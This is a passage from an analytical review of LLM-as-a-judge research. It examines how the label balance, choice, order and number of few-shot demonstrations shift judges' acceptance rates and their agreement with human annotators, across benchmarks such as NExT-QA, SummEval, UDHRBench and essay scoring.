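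The paper's own table gives this account little support. If the judge leaned towards Yes, it should accept more than humans do when its demonstrations are balanced. On NExT-QA it accepted slightly less than the humans with both balanced sets, and on MSVD-QA it was two points below them with one set and 2.5 above with the other. These figures show no clear lean in either direction, although the paper says the judge "already rests slightly above human consensus".

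A shared shift would also require an unusual distribution of answers. On NExT-QA, the accept-heavy set raised acceptance by about 31 points over the average of the balanced sets, while the reject-heavy set did not lower it. Equal and opposite shifts could produce this result only if nearly a third of the answers sat just below the judge's threshold for Yes and almost none sat the same distance above it. That is possible, but confirming it would require log-odds, which the study does not include. Ahmad and colleagues present their account as an interpretation and propose measuring the log-odds next.

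The simplest alternative explanation for the jump is something about the accept-heavy set other than its mix of labels. There is only one such set, and all four of its demonstrations differ from those in the other sets. MSVD-QA provides new questions but reuses the same four demonstrations, so it is only a partial replication. With 200 answers per benchmark, chance variation among the answers cannot explain a 29.5-point gap, but chance variation in the choice of demonstrations is much harder to rule out.

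Besides its labels, the accept-heavy set differs from the others in one known way. It has one question about causes and two about the timing of events, while the others have two about causes and one about timing. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this cannot matter much because acceptance rates differ by only about nine points across categories of test question. But that figure is for the questions being judged, not the ones in the demonstrations. Still, changing the category of one demonstration seems unlikely to have caused so large a jump.

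Two other differences look more serious. The first is label order, which the team kept fixed within each set across conditions but which can still differ between sets. A set with three Yeses is more likely to end on a Yes, and in the early GPT-3 experiments the last label could outweigh the majority. The second is how strict a standard the verdicts convey. The instructions count indirect matches as Yes, so an accept-heavy set could include some loose matches and teach the judge to accept them. That would be an effect of mapping, and there is no reason to expect an equal and opposite effect from a reject-heavy set.

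Prompts with a single demonstration provide further evidence. On the full NExT-QA test set, the judge accepted an average of 61.0% of answers with the two sets whose demonstration was a Yes, and 55.9% with the two whose demonstration was a No. On MSVD-QA the averages were 78.4% and 71.0%. These differences are in the direction expected if the label influences the judge, and one of the Yes sets has the standard mix of categories. But much of the gap comes from one No set with unusually low acceptance, and on NExT-QA the other No set had slightly higher acceptance than one of the Yes sets. The model that wrote the answers also saw the demonstration in these runs, so the difference may come from the answers rather than the judge.

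Ahmad and colleagues recommend using equal numbers of each verdict in the demonstrations. In their data, humans accepted 56.5% and 63.5% of the answers, so a balanced set also came close to matching the human acceptance rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether it is better to balance the verdicts or to match the rate at which people accept answers. The two policies would produce different sets of demonstrations on a task where people accept nine outputs in ten.

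### Variation between draws

The same study shows how much results can depend on which demonstrations are drawn from the pool. The judge accepted 55.11% of answers on the NExT-QA test set with no demonstrations and 71.20% with one demonstration from the pilot set, an apparent gain of 16.09 points. A team that had tried only the pilot set would probably have reported a large benefit from prompting.

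The five draws gave these results on NExT-QA with one demonstration and four video frames:

| Draw | Acceptance rate | Change from zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 71.20% | +16.09 |
| Reject-heavy | 58.74% | +3.63 |
| Accept-heavy | 58.40% | +3.29 |
| Balanced, first set | 53.06% | −2.05 |
| Balanced, second set | 63.56% | +8.45 |
| Mean | 60.99% | +5.88 |

(The names refer to the sets of four. Here each prompt contained only one demonstration.)

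The standard deviation across the five draws is 6.81 points, so the mean gain of 5.88 points has a standard error of 6.81/√5 = 3.05 and a t-statistic of 1.93 (p = 0.126). The 95% interval runs from about −2.6 to +14.3 points, so the data are compatible with either a small loss or a substantial gain. On MSVD-QA, the mean over the five draws was about three points below zero-shot.

Results with four demonstrations look much steadier only if the accept-heavy set is left out. Ahmad and colleagues exclude it as an artefact and report a range of 4.2 points on NExT-QA. With it, the range is 28.6 points. Excluding the set makes sense for estimating the variation among sets without an accept skew, but the smaller range would mislead someone who draws four demonstrations at random without checking their labels.

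The paper calls these numbers accuracy, but they are the judge's acceptance rates. They also combine the demonstrations' effects on the answer generator and on the judge, because both received the demonstrations in the full test runs. A higher rate could therefore mean better answers, answers in a format closer to the reference, or a more lenient judge. Ahmad and colleagues think that phrase-length examples led the generator to write longer answers, which would help on NExT-QA and hurt on MSVD-QA.

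The mixing also affects one of the paper's headline results. On the full test sets, acceptance with the accept-heavy set was 26.8 points above the average of the other three controlled sets on NExT-QA and 15.6 points above it on MSVD-QA. These differences combine both effects. The gaps of 29.5 and 19.5 points from human consensus were measured on the fixed answers, so they are due to the judge alone.

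### Judges that accept too readily

Ahmad and colleagues cite an earlier experiment from *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) as support for their one-way effect. In that experiment, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. All 14 then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models.

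Most of the judges recognized over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were marked valid by all 14 judges. High overall accuracy hid this problem because only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. A judge with rates of 96% and 25% would match the experts on 0.925 × 0.96 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 90.7% of items, compared with 92.5% for a judge that called everything valid.

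This profile closely resembles that of the video judge with accept-heavy demonstrations, which accepted 94% of the good NExT-QA answers and rejected 24% of the bad ones. But it is weak independent evidence that judges naturally lean towards acceptance, because the prompt that Jain and colleagues gave their judges contained a worked example of feedback with the verdict "valid". Jain and colleagues did not test an example of invalid feedback for comparison, so the demonstration may have caused some of the leniency.

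Their remedy is to estimate how lenient each judge is and correct for it. Let g be the share of a model's outputs that are truly valid, a the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and r the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. The judge's overall acceptance rate is then

P = g·a + (1 − g)(1 − r)

With a = 0.96 and r = 0.25, a model that is right 80% of the time has an acceptance rate of 0.768 + 0.150 = 0.918. Solving the equation for g recovers the 80%. Jain and colleagues estimated all the rates jointly across judges and models. When they used human labels for five of the models, the largest error on the sixth was 1.2 percentage points. With the best voting scheme, which rejected an item if at least four of the 14 judges did, the largest error was 2.8 points.

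The correction assumes that a and r stay constant, but the video experiment shows how easily they can change. The judge rejected 62% of the bad NExT-QA answers with the second balanced set and 24% with the accept-heavy one. Anyone using the correction would have to re-estimate a and r after changing the judge's demonstrations.

Nor do all judges lean towards acceptance. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) had 18 models score essays without demonstrations, and 12 of them gave lower scores than human raters on average. The direction differed even between two versions of the DeepSeek-V4 model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a similar split in their exam-marking task. On answers where at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, though not all, every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection and every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false acceptance. (The answers came from another Gemini model, so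 favouritism may have played a part.)

If a judge's default lean towards one answer causes the one-way shift, a judge that leans towards No should show the reverse pattern, with reject-heavy demonstrations having the larger effect. Ahmad and colleagues tested only one judge, so they could not check this.

### Scores instead of Yes or No

*The Impact of Example Selection in Few-Shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring* (Yoshida, 2024) used a more thorough design to study scoring, though with older models. Six versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored 72 essays by learners of English. The prompts contained up to three example essays in every possible sequence of high, medium and low ratings, with three different selections of essays for each sequence. This design lets readers separate the effect of the mix of ratings from the effect of their order, without relying on a single selection of examples.

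The mix of labels made no statistically significant difference to the scores from any GPT-4 version, and its effects in GPT-3.5 were small and inconsistent. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 gave slightly higher scores when more of the examples were low-rated, the opposite of majority-label bias. It may have scored items higher by contrast with the weak examples.

The order of the examples mattered more. For that version of GPT-3.5, Yoshida's regression implies that ending on a low-rated essay instead of a high-rated one, with the same mix of ratings, lowered scores by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the drop was about 0.06 points. These results strengthen the concern that the last label in the accept-heavy video set may have caused some of that set's effect.

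A score attached to a reference answer can also influence the score a judge gives. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* after a single example at one score level shifted the scores of unrelated outputs in work on a financial assistant. In their main experiments, the judge saw a reference answer to the same question, labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models tended to give scores close to it.

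Adding a reference labelled 5 to the prompt changed between 35% and 49% of scores. Many of these changes were probably improvements, since references with full marks also gave some of the best correlations with human scores. The researchers had models write a weaker answer for each lower score, so the judge may have reacted to the text, the label or both. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) avoids this problem by attaching randomly chosen scores from a supposed earlier judge to the answer under review. A similar experiment could attach random scores to demonstrations.

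### Newer models and comparisons between answers

Experiments with more recent judges add examples but do not vary their label balance. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartJudgeBench*, asked models whether an edited chart followed its instructions without introducing new faults. They compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing four demonstrations, and measured the share of faulty charts that the judge rejected:

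| Judge | Zero-shot | Four demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 64.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 54.6% | 58.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 27.9% | 32.2% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 32.6% | 32.0% |

Demonstrations can make a strong judge stricter towards bad outputs, so they do not always make judges accept more. But the comparison does not show how many good charts the judges rejected. The improvement could come from spotting faults better or just from rejecting more charts overall.

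Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, varied the quality of a single example. Their judge, GPT-5.4, scored four responses to a question from 1 to 10, and a judgment counted as correct only if the best response alone had the highest score. The example was a response to a different question, shown with a score that GPT-5.4 itself had given it. Accuracy was 71.7% with no example, 72.4% with a good response as the example and 73.8% with a bad one. When eight scores were averaged per response, the benefit almost disappeared, with accuracy at 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad one.

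Those small differences in accuracy are weak evidence about leniency. If an example raises all four scores by one point, the same output still wins, so a large shift in scores could leave accuracy unchanged. Choosing between outputs is therefore safer than accepting or rejecting them one at a time, provided the scores do not tie at the top of the scale.

When a judge compares two answers directly, its labels are "first" and "second", so an imbalance in the demonstrations would bias it towards one position instead of making it lenient. Swapping the two answers would expose this bias, but none of these experiments varied how often the first answer won in the demonstrations.

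## Comparisons with human labels: no examples, a few, or many

Demonstrations with mostly "accept" verdicts raised the video judge's acceptance rate without bringing its verdicts closer to people's. Researchers have compared zero-shot and few-shot judges with human labels on many tasks to find out how often demonstrations help. They first need to decide how much agreement is enough, because an accuracy of 65% against the majority label could be poor on one task and better than most individual annotators achieve on another.

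### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the annotators themselves as the standard. Their test checks whether a judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its members does. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The steps are:

1. Leave out one annotator, j.
2. For each item that j labelled, compute the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as j. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the remaining annotators' ratings instead.
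3. Let F be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as j, and H the share on which j does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether F is significantly greater than H − ε, where ε is an allowance for the judge's lower cost. If it is, the judge wins against j.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

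The average of F over all annotators is the "average advantage probability", which Calderon and colleagues use to compare judges.

On the six summaries that Ana, Ben and Cleo marked, with Cleo left out, the judge matches both Ana and Ben on five and one of them on the sixth. Cleo does equally well on summaries 2, 4 and 6 and worse on the other three. The judge therefore does at least as well as Cleo on all six (F = 1), and Cleo does at least as well as the judge on three (H = 0.5). With Ben left out, F is 1 and H is 5/6. With Ana left out, both are 1, because the judge gave the same verdicts as Ana. F is 1 in all three cases, so the average advantage probability is 1.

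Yet this judge agreed with Cleo no more often than a coin flip would. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge that always predicts the majority label gets a perfect score. The test therefore measures how well a judge represents a group, and passing it is little evidence of how well the judge predicts one target annotator. They suggest a modified version for subjective tasks in which minority opinions matter.

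Whether a judge passes also depends heavily on ε. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. If H is 0.85 for an expert, F only has to be significantly above 0.65, so a judge can pass while doing worse than the experts it would replace. When they varied ε for four models, nearly every model passed on every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05.

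### What four demonstrations changed

Calderon and colleagues ran the zero-shot tests with six models on ten datasets, from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. Two of the models could not process images, which left 56 combinations of model and dataset, and the judge passed in 25 of them. The few-shot tests covered only four of the models and five of the datasets. Each few-shot prompt contained four randomly chosen demonstrations with the annotators' majority labels. The average advantage probabilities, without and with demonstrations, were:

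| Dataset | Gemini-1.5-Flash | Gemini-1.5-Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAX (how two words are related) | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.62 |
| LGBTeen (quality of support for queer teenagers) | 0.74 → 0.83 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.78 → 0.77 |
| MT-Bench (which of two conversations is better) | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.76 → 0.77 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.73 → 0.74 |
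| SummEval (ratings of summaries) | 0.48 → 0.76 | 0.43 → 0.77 | 0.49 → 0.74 | 0.53 → 0.79 |
| 10K Prompts (ratings of prompts) | 0.66 → 0.76 | 0.61 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.72 | 0.76 → 0.78 |

In Calderon and colleagues' results, the score rose with demonstrations in 13 of the 20 cases, fell in five and stayed the same in two. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that demonstrations improved nearly all the judges. The average gain was 0.28 on SummEval and less than 0.02 on the other four datasets. The number of passes rose from one to five, but the one judge that had passed without demonstrations, GPT-4o on LGBTeen, failed with them.

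The SummEval gain came largely from the judges using the scale differently. Experts rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four aspects, and gave a 5 for consistency 89% of the time and for fluency 88%. Without demonstrations, GPT-4o gave a 5 for consistency 34% of the time and for fluency 3%. With four demonstrations, those figures rose to 66% and 58%. On coherence, where the experts' ratings were more spread out, GPT-4o's ratings also rose but didn't match the experts' distribution any better.

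A judge can get a high advantage probability on SummEval without telling good summaries from bad ones. Mistral-v3, a small model, had the highest zero-shot advantage probability of all six models, although its ratings correlated with the experts' at only 0.12. It gave a 5 for consistency 97% of the time. The four few-shot judges improved their correlations by 0.06 to 0.15, but those correlations apparently pool the four aspects, so a judge could raise them just by learning which aspects usually get high marks.

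*AltRA-Test* applies the same idea to more recent models and to data in which different people labelled different items. It replaces one randomly chosen human label per item with the judge's label and checks whether disagreement rises by more than 10%. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges prompted to reason step by step passed in 71 of 201 cases. Using the best of five prompting techniques for each judge raised this to 95. Part of the increase is probably due to selection, since the best of five noisy results tends to look better than a typical one.

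### Changing the threshold or improving detection

*UDHRBench* (2026) separates the two kinds of error that accuracy combines. Two annotators labelled chatbot answers as aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and four models judged 3,356 of them. One prompt gave detailed instructions, and another added four demonstrations, a clear case and a borderline case for each verdict. The researchers removed those four items from the test set.

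The counts of verdicts give the following errors and kappas, without and with the demonstrations:

| Judge | Missed violations | False alarms | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 112 → 129 | 252 → 215 | 0.76 → 0.77 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 198 → 206 | 195 → 145 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 229 → 258 | 153 → 135 | 0.74 → 0.73 |
| Fanar-C-2-27B | 318 → 224 | 16 → 48 | 0.34 → 0.51 |

(Fanar, a Qatari model, judged only about 2,200 answers because its safety filter refused the others.)

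GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Grok became more lenient, while Fanar, which had missed three-quarters of the violations, became stricter. A pull towards the even split of verdicts in the demonstrations cannot explain this pattern, because the three judges that became more lenient already accepted more than half of the answers. The borderline cases may have shown the judges where the annotators drew the line, but at best imprecisely, because Gemini and Grok moved further from the human acceptance rate.

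*UDHRBench* concludes that the demonstrations changed how strict the judges were but did not make them better at detecting violations. Grok's results fit that conclusion, since it made fewer errors of one kind but more of the other and did slightly worse overall. Gemini made 42 fewer errors in total, so its detection may have improved somewhat.

Essay scoring shows a larger gain of the same kind. In *Specialists or Generalists?* (2026), a single judge scored essays both with no examples and with 12, two for each score level. The examples raised agreement with human scores from 0.566 to 0.717 on quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes a disagreement by the square of its size. Exact matches rose only from 49.1% to 54.0%, so the examples seem to have mainly reduced large errors. Splitting the work among several specialized judges raised the weighted kappa by less than 0.03.

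Labelled essays can also correct a judge's scores without being in the prompt. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, the best zero-shot model reached a weighted kappa of 0.604, and the models' scores clustered in the middle of the scale. The researchers then used 100 human-scored essays to map model scores onto the human scale. They argue that calibration, rather than model capacity, limited the zero-shot judges. But even after the mapping, every model scored below the 0.688 achieved by predicting from essay length alone. Combining three models with length reached 0.758. The two essay studies differ in their models and set-up, so we can't tell from their figures whether labelled essays are more useful inside the prompt or outside it.

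### Gains and costs beside other methods

Lail and Markham put a price on the alternatives. Besides the scored example described earlier, they tried two other ways to help their judge pick the best of four responses: adding one sentence of criteria, such as a reminder to check that mathematical reasoning is valid, and averaging eight scores for each response. Costs are relative to GPT-5.4 scoring each response once:

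| Set-up | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| GPT-5.4, one score, with scored example | 72.4–73.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.4, one score, with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, with scored example | 81.7% | 5.6× |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3× |
| GPT-5.4 mini, eight scores, with criterion | 81.5% | 1.2× |
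| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores | 84.8% | 1.3× |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, eight scores, with criterion | 85.8% | 1.3× |

The example was the least effective of these additions. One sentence of criteria was more effective and added almost no cost, and a small model that scored each response eight times beat a large one that scored it once. Using the small model's uncertainty to decide how many times to call the large one gave 74.9% accuracy at 1.6× the baseline cost, while eight scores from GPT-5.4 mini alone gave 79.2% at 1.2×.

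Averaging helps partly because the scoring rule counts any tie for first place as an error. Single scores from 1 to 10 often tie, and averaging reduced the share of ties from 20.4% to 4.5%. A judge that accepts or rejects individual outputs might not gain as much.

The comparison also doesn't fairly test demonstrations with human verdicts. GPT-5.4 scored the example, so the score could not convey a standard the model lacked. An example from a different category of question worked as well as a good response from the same category, which suggests that it merely gave the judge a reference point on the scale. Lail and Markham also switched off the models' reasoning. Their results are good evidence against adding model-scored examples once a judge averages several scores, but they don't show what four expert verdicts would add.

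### Many-shot judging and the problem of consistency

An early study of many-shot judging relied on model judgments throughout. In *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o, then a leading model, grade LLaMA3-70B's answers to 200 school mathematics problems on a scale of 1 to 10. The prompts contained up to 128 demonstrations, chosen at random for each problem. The scores and rationales in these demonstrations came from earlier zero-shot grading, apparently by GPT-4o itself.

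In a preliminary check without demonstrations, two rounds of grading gave different grades to nearly half the answers. Adding demonstrations with rationales made repeated gradings more consistent, but adding ungraded questions and answers made almost no difference.

Song and colleagues then tested whether the more consistent evaluations were also better by having GPT-4o compare the many-shot evaluations with the zero-shot ones. GPT-4o increasingly preferred the many-shot evaluations as the number of demonstrations grew, even after the researchers combined results from both orders of presentation to reduce position bias.

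Neither result shows closer agreement with people. The demonstrations contained a model's verdicts, so GPT-4o could learn from them to apply that model's standard more consistently, but they gave it no information about human standards. Scores could also have become more consistent because the demonstrations led GPT-4o to give the most common score more often. The quality comparison measured which evaluations GPT-4o preferred, and it may have preferred longer explanations or ones that resembled its own writing. The mathematics problems have known answers, so the researchers could have checked without human graders whether correct answers received higher scores than incorrect ones.

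Song and colleagues argue that a judge need not be perfectly accurate, as long as its results are highly consistent. Tiwari's two judges were consistent but matched human scores poorly, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that judges can also agree with one another while matching human scores poorly. Three model judges and three people rated legal reasoning about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement (alpha) was 0.41 among the models but only 0.09 among the people. The correlation between each model's scores and the human average was between 0.16 and 0.33. Low correlations were likely for any judge, because the three people barely agreed and their average was therefore noisy. But the models' much higher agreement with one another must have come from something the human raters did not share.

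### Accuracy against the number of examples

*AltRA-Test* varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 15 on five datasets and mostly found little change beyond three to five, though results differed between models and datasets. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found similar variation when models judged whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to checking a summary. Mistral did best with 2, 3 or 10 examples, depending on the dataset, and Gemma 2 did best with 10 or 15. When scores are noisy, the best number is partly luck, so a best value of three instead of two means little.

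For larger numbers, most of the evidence comes from tasks other than judging, and it includes several declines:

- *AdapShot* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. Qwen2.5-7B needed 256 to 512 examples to do its best on most tasks.
- In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), all the models tested improved at first, peaked and then declined, with a sharp drop beyond 900 examples. Fine-tuning continued to improve as the amount of data grew.
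- *On LLM-Based Scientific Inductive Reasoning Beyond Equations* (2025) found three different patterns on one chemistry task. More examples helped GPT-4.1, hurt Claude-3.5-Haiku and had no clear effect on Gemini-2.5-Flash.

The model's prior knowledge of the task seems to matter as much as the length of the prompt. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 did no better on academic benchmarks with many examples than with a few, and suggests that the model already had the knowledge those tests require. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models had to infer altered rules of arithmetic from the examples. GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, both reasoning models, improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while Llama3 8B's performance dropped sharply after 128 examples.

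By analogy, and as the Bayesian account predicts, a judge should need few demonstrations to apply a standard it already shares with the annotators, and more to learn an unusual one. The declines in performance with hundreds of examples are weaker evidence about judges, because many involve small or older models, and some of the losses in the cheat-sheet experiments came from badly formatted output, which is less likely when the judge only has to return one word.

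Few-shot prompting is also harder to apply to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, because a demonstration normally records a verdict but not the thinking that led to it. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) points out that few-shot prompting poorly suits judges that write a report of several paragraphs before the score, because expert reports always differ and there is no single correct one to show. Greater reasoning effort can be another way to improve results, and it helped on average in *AltRA-Test*. But demonstrations are not necessarily redundant, since they made Gemini-3-Pro much stricter towards faulty charts in ChartJudgeBench.

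### Why the gains differ

Demonstrations have helped most on tasks where people use a rating scale in a way that the instructions do not convey. The SummEval experts rarely gave less than a 5 for fluency, which a judge could hardly have guessed from a definition of fluency. On MT-Bench, a judge only has to choose between two conversations, so it has no scale to learn, and the demonstrations changed the advantage probability by at most 0.01.

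Four examples can also be too few to describe the task. WAX has 16 labels, so four demonstrations leave at least 12 without an example. Two WAX annotators chose the same label only a third of the time, which also limits what any judge can learn about a shared standard.

Whether stronger or weaker judges gain more from examples depends on what they get wrong. In UDHRBench the weakest judge gained most, because its main fault was extreme leniency, which a few examples of violations were enough to reduce. In ChartJudgeBench the strongest judges gained most, and the weaker ones hardly improved. Finding a fault in a chart requires reading the chart accurately as well as applying the right standard, and four examples probably can't make a judge read charts accurately. A model that already agrees closely with the annotators has little left to gain from help with either.

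Demonstrations can help less when the rubric is good. Lail and Markham tested a rubric criterion together with a scored example, using eight scores per response. Adding the example made almost no difference to accuracy without the criterion, and with the criterion accuracy went from 83.6% to 82.6%, which is within the margin of error. But instructions and demonstrations are not always interchangeable. In *UDHRBench*, more detailed instructions lowered the share of violations that Fanar caught from 32% to 26%, and adding four examples to those instructions raised it to 45%.

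A zero-shot baseline needs the same instructions as the few-shot prompt to separate the effect of the examples from that of the rubric. Ahmad and colleagues recommend using such a baseline and averaging results over at least four draws of demonstrations. None of the gains from human-labelled examples on SummEval, the human-rights answers or the essays was averaged this way, so some of them may depend as much on a lucky draw as the video judge's 16-point gain did.

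## Experiments on which examples to choose and how to order them

Choosing demonstrations deliberately should leave less to luck, and researchers and software companies have tried several ways of doing so. For a judge that accepts or rejects summaries, they would work like this:

| Method | Procedure | Failure it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw k items from the pool by lot. | Someone picks examples that suit their own view of the task. |
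| Fixed | Pick k items once, often by hand, and use them in every prompt. | Two similar summaries get different verdicts because their prompts had different examples. |
| Balanced by class | Sort the pool by verdict and draw n items from each group. | One verdict dominates the prompt or is missing from it. |
| Nearest neighbours | Convert every item into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each new summary, take the k items with the closest numbers. | The examples have nothing to do with the summary. |
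| Clustering | Sort the pool into k groups of similar items and take one item from each. | Several examples make the same point, and some kinds of item have no example. |
| Disagreement | Measure how evenly annotators split on each item, and pick items at a chosen level. | All the examples are easy, so none shows where the line falls. |
| Past errors | Run the judge on labelled items and keep those it got wrong, with the right verdict. | The judge repeats a known mistake. |

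*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Es, 2025) compared three of these methods on the same task. Nine models judged whether an answer covered all the points in an expert's grading notes, and Es scored their verdicts against human verdicts on about 200 items. The average F1 across the models was 84.1 without examples, 84.3 with random examples, 84.7 with nearest neighbours and 85.9 with a fixed set. Nearest neighbours beat random examples for only four of the nine models.

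The model mattered far more than the method of selecting examples. With every method, Claude Opus 4 gained 5 to 9 points from examples, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 9 to 13. The post does not state whether the pool excluded the test items, which matters most for nearest-neighbour selection.

Choosing examples by similarity can also mislead the model. Parry and colleagues give the example of the film review "Too slow for a science fiction", whose nearest neighbour, "Ideally paced for a science fiction", has almost the same words but the opposite verdict. They suggest training the search to favour examples that have led the model to correct answers, and using more examples for items that are hard to classify.

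### Equal numbers of each verdict

If people reject one summary in ten, four random demonstrations will include no rejections 66% of the time (0.9⁴). *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning* (Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested a remedy, drawing the same number of examples from every class, on three models and four classification datasets. Each experiment was repeated with ten different draws.

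The clearest gains were on a rare class, optimism, which made up 8.7% of a dataset of tweets sorted by emotion. Replacing ordinary random examples with the same number of balanced ones, in random order, raised the F1 for optimism from 0.568 to 0.618 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.439 to 0.497 for Mixtral-8x7B and from 0.619 to 0.628 for Llama-3.3-70B. False positives lower F1, so the gains did not come only from guessing "optimism" more often.

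This is encouraging for judges used mainly to catch rare bad outputs. However, Szczęsny and colleagues leave the effect on the overall distribution of answers to future work. A judge could catch more bad outputs and still produce the wrong acceptance rate, which was the main danger in the video experiment.

### Items on which annotators disagreed

A summary that every annotator accepts reveals little about where they draw the line. Entropy measures how evenly their verdicts are split:

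H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where p(v) is the share of annotators who gave verdict v. If three of four annotators accept a summary and one rejects it, H = −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25) = 0.562. If they split two and two, H = ln 2 = 0.693, the maximum for two verdicts. A unanimous verdict has an entropy of 0.

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, used entropy to choose examples for detecting sexism, hate speech and offensive language in five English datasets. A program called MACE first estimated how reliable each annotator was, and the entropy measured how uncertain the label remained given those estimates, rather than how evenly the raw votes were split. A lone dissenter therefore counts for more if their estimated reliability is high.

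Six models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then classified messages with 20 examples in the prompt, ten per class. The examples were the ten with the highest entropy in each class, ten from around the class's median entropy, or ten at random. Each set appeared both grouped by label, with the harmless messages first, and shuffled. These are the average macro-F1 scores, which give the rare class as much weight as the common one:

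| Examples | Grouped by label | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Median entropy | 0.683 | 0.676 |
| Highest entropy | 0.667 | 0.681 |
| Random | 0.673 | 0.675 |

Median-entropy examples produced the top score on three of the five datasets, and Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco conclude that they generally work best. But their average advantage over random examples is at most 0.01, while shuffling the highest-entropy examples changed their average by 0.014. Including examples made a much larger difference. The average without them was 0.572, though that figure is artificially low because Qwen2.5-72B often failed to answer in the required format without examples, in 84% of cases on one dataset, and each failure counted as "harmless".

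The study calls its median-entropy examples "ambiguous", which is misleading for most of the datasets. On SBIC, a set of offensive posts, the median entropy was 0.074, which corresponds to 98.6% confidence in one label. Only the sexism dataset had a median close to an even split, at 0.651. So on SBIC, at least, the result supports choosing typical examples over the most disputed ones. That makes sense if the labels of disputed items are close to arbitrary, because the demonstration then presents an uncertain label as certain.

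Fine-tuning often did better still. HateBERT is a much smaller model of the encoder type, which people typically train to classify text instead of generating it. After training on each dataset, it beat the best prompted model on three of the five:

| Dataset | Best prompted model | Fine-tuned HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| EDOS (sexism) | 0.752 | 0.831 |
| Brexit (hate speech) | 0.812 | 0.659 |
| GAB (hate speech) | 0.713 | 0.631 |
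| MD (offensive language) | 0.761 | 0.766 |
| SBIC (offensive language) | 0.803 | 0.846 |

The Brexit set had only 784 training messages, which may explain HateBERT's poor score there, but it also lost on GAB, which had about 22,000. For a task with thousands of labeled examples, a fine-tuned classifier is at least worth testing before spending time selecting 20 examples for a prompt.

### Clustered examples for judging stories

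*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a judge that rates short stories from 1 to 5 on authenticity, empathy, engagement, emotional effect and narrative complexity. The researchers had 97 stories with human ratings on these scales. They set aside 20% (about 19 stories) as the demonstration pool and tested the judge on the rest.

To choose the examples, they treated each story's five ratings as the coordinates of a point and used k-means clustering to sort the points into k groups around k centres. They then took representative stories from the groups. This covers different patterns of ratings, such as high engagement with low complexity, but it doesn't ensure variety in subject or style.

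The researchers measured agreement with the average human rating using the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings. Averaged over the five scales, Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.573 with five examples, 0.606 with seven and 0.578 with ten. With fewer than 80 test stories, differences of that size could easily be chance. An ensemble that used the best set-up for each scale reached 0.644. The researchers call this figure likely optimistic, because they chose the set-ups on the same stories they used to test the ensemble.

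The earlier zero-shot judge for these stories, GPT-4o, reached about 0.51. But the newer judge used different models in addition to examples, and it was not compared with a version given randomly chosen examples, so we can't tell what the clustering contributed.

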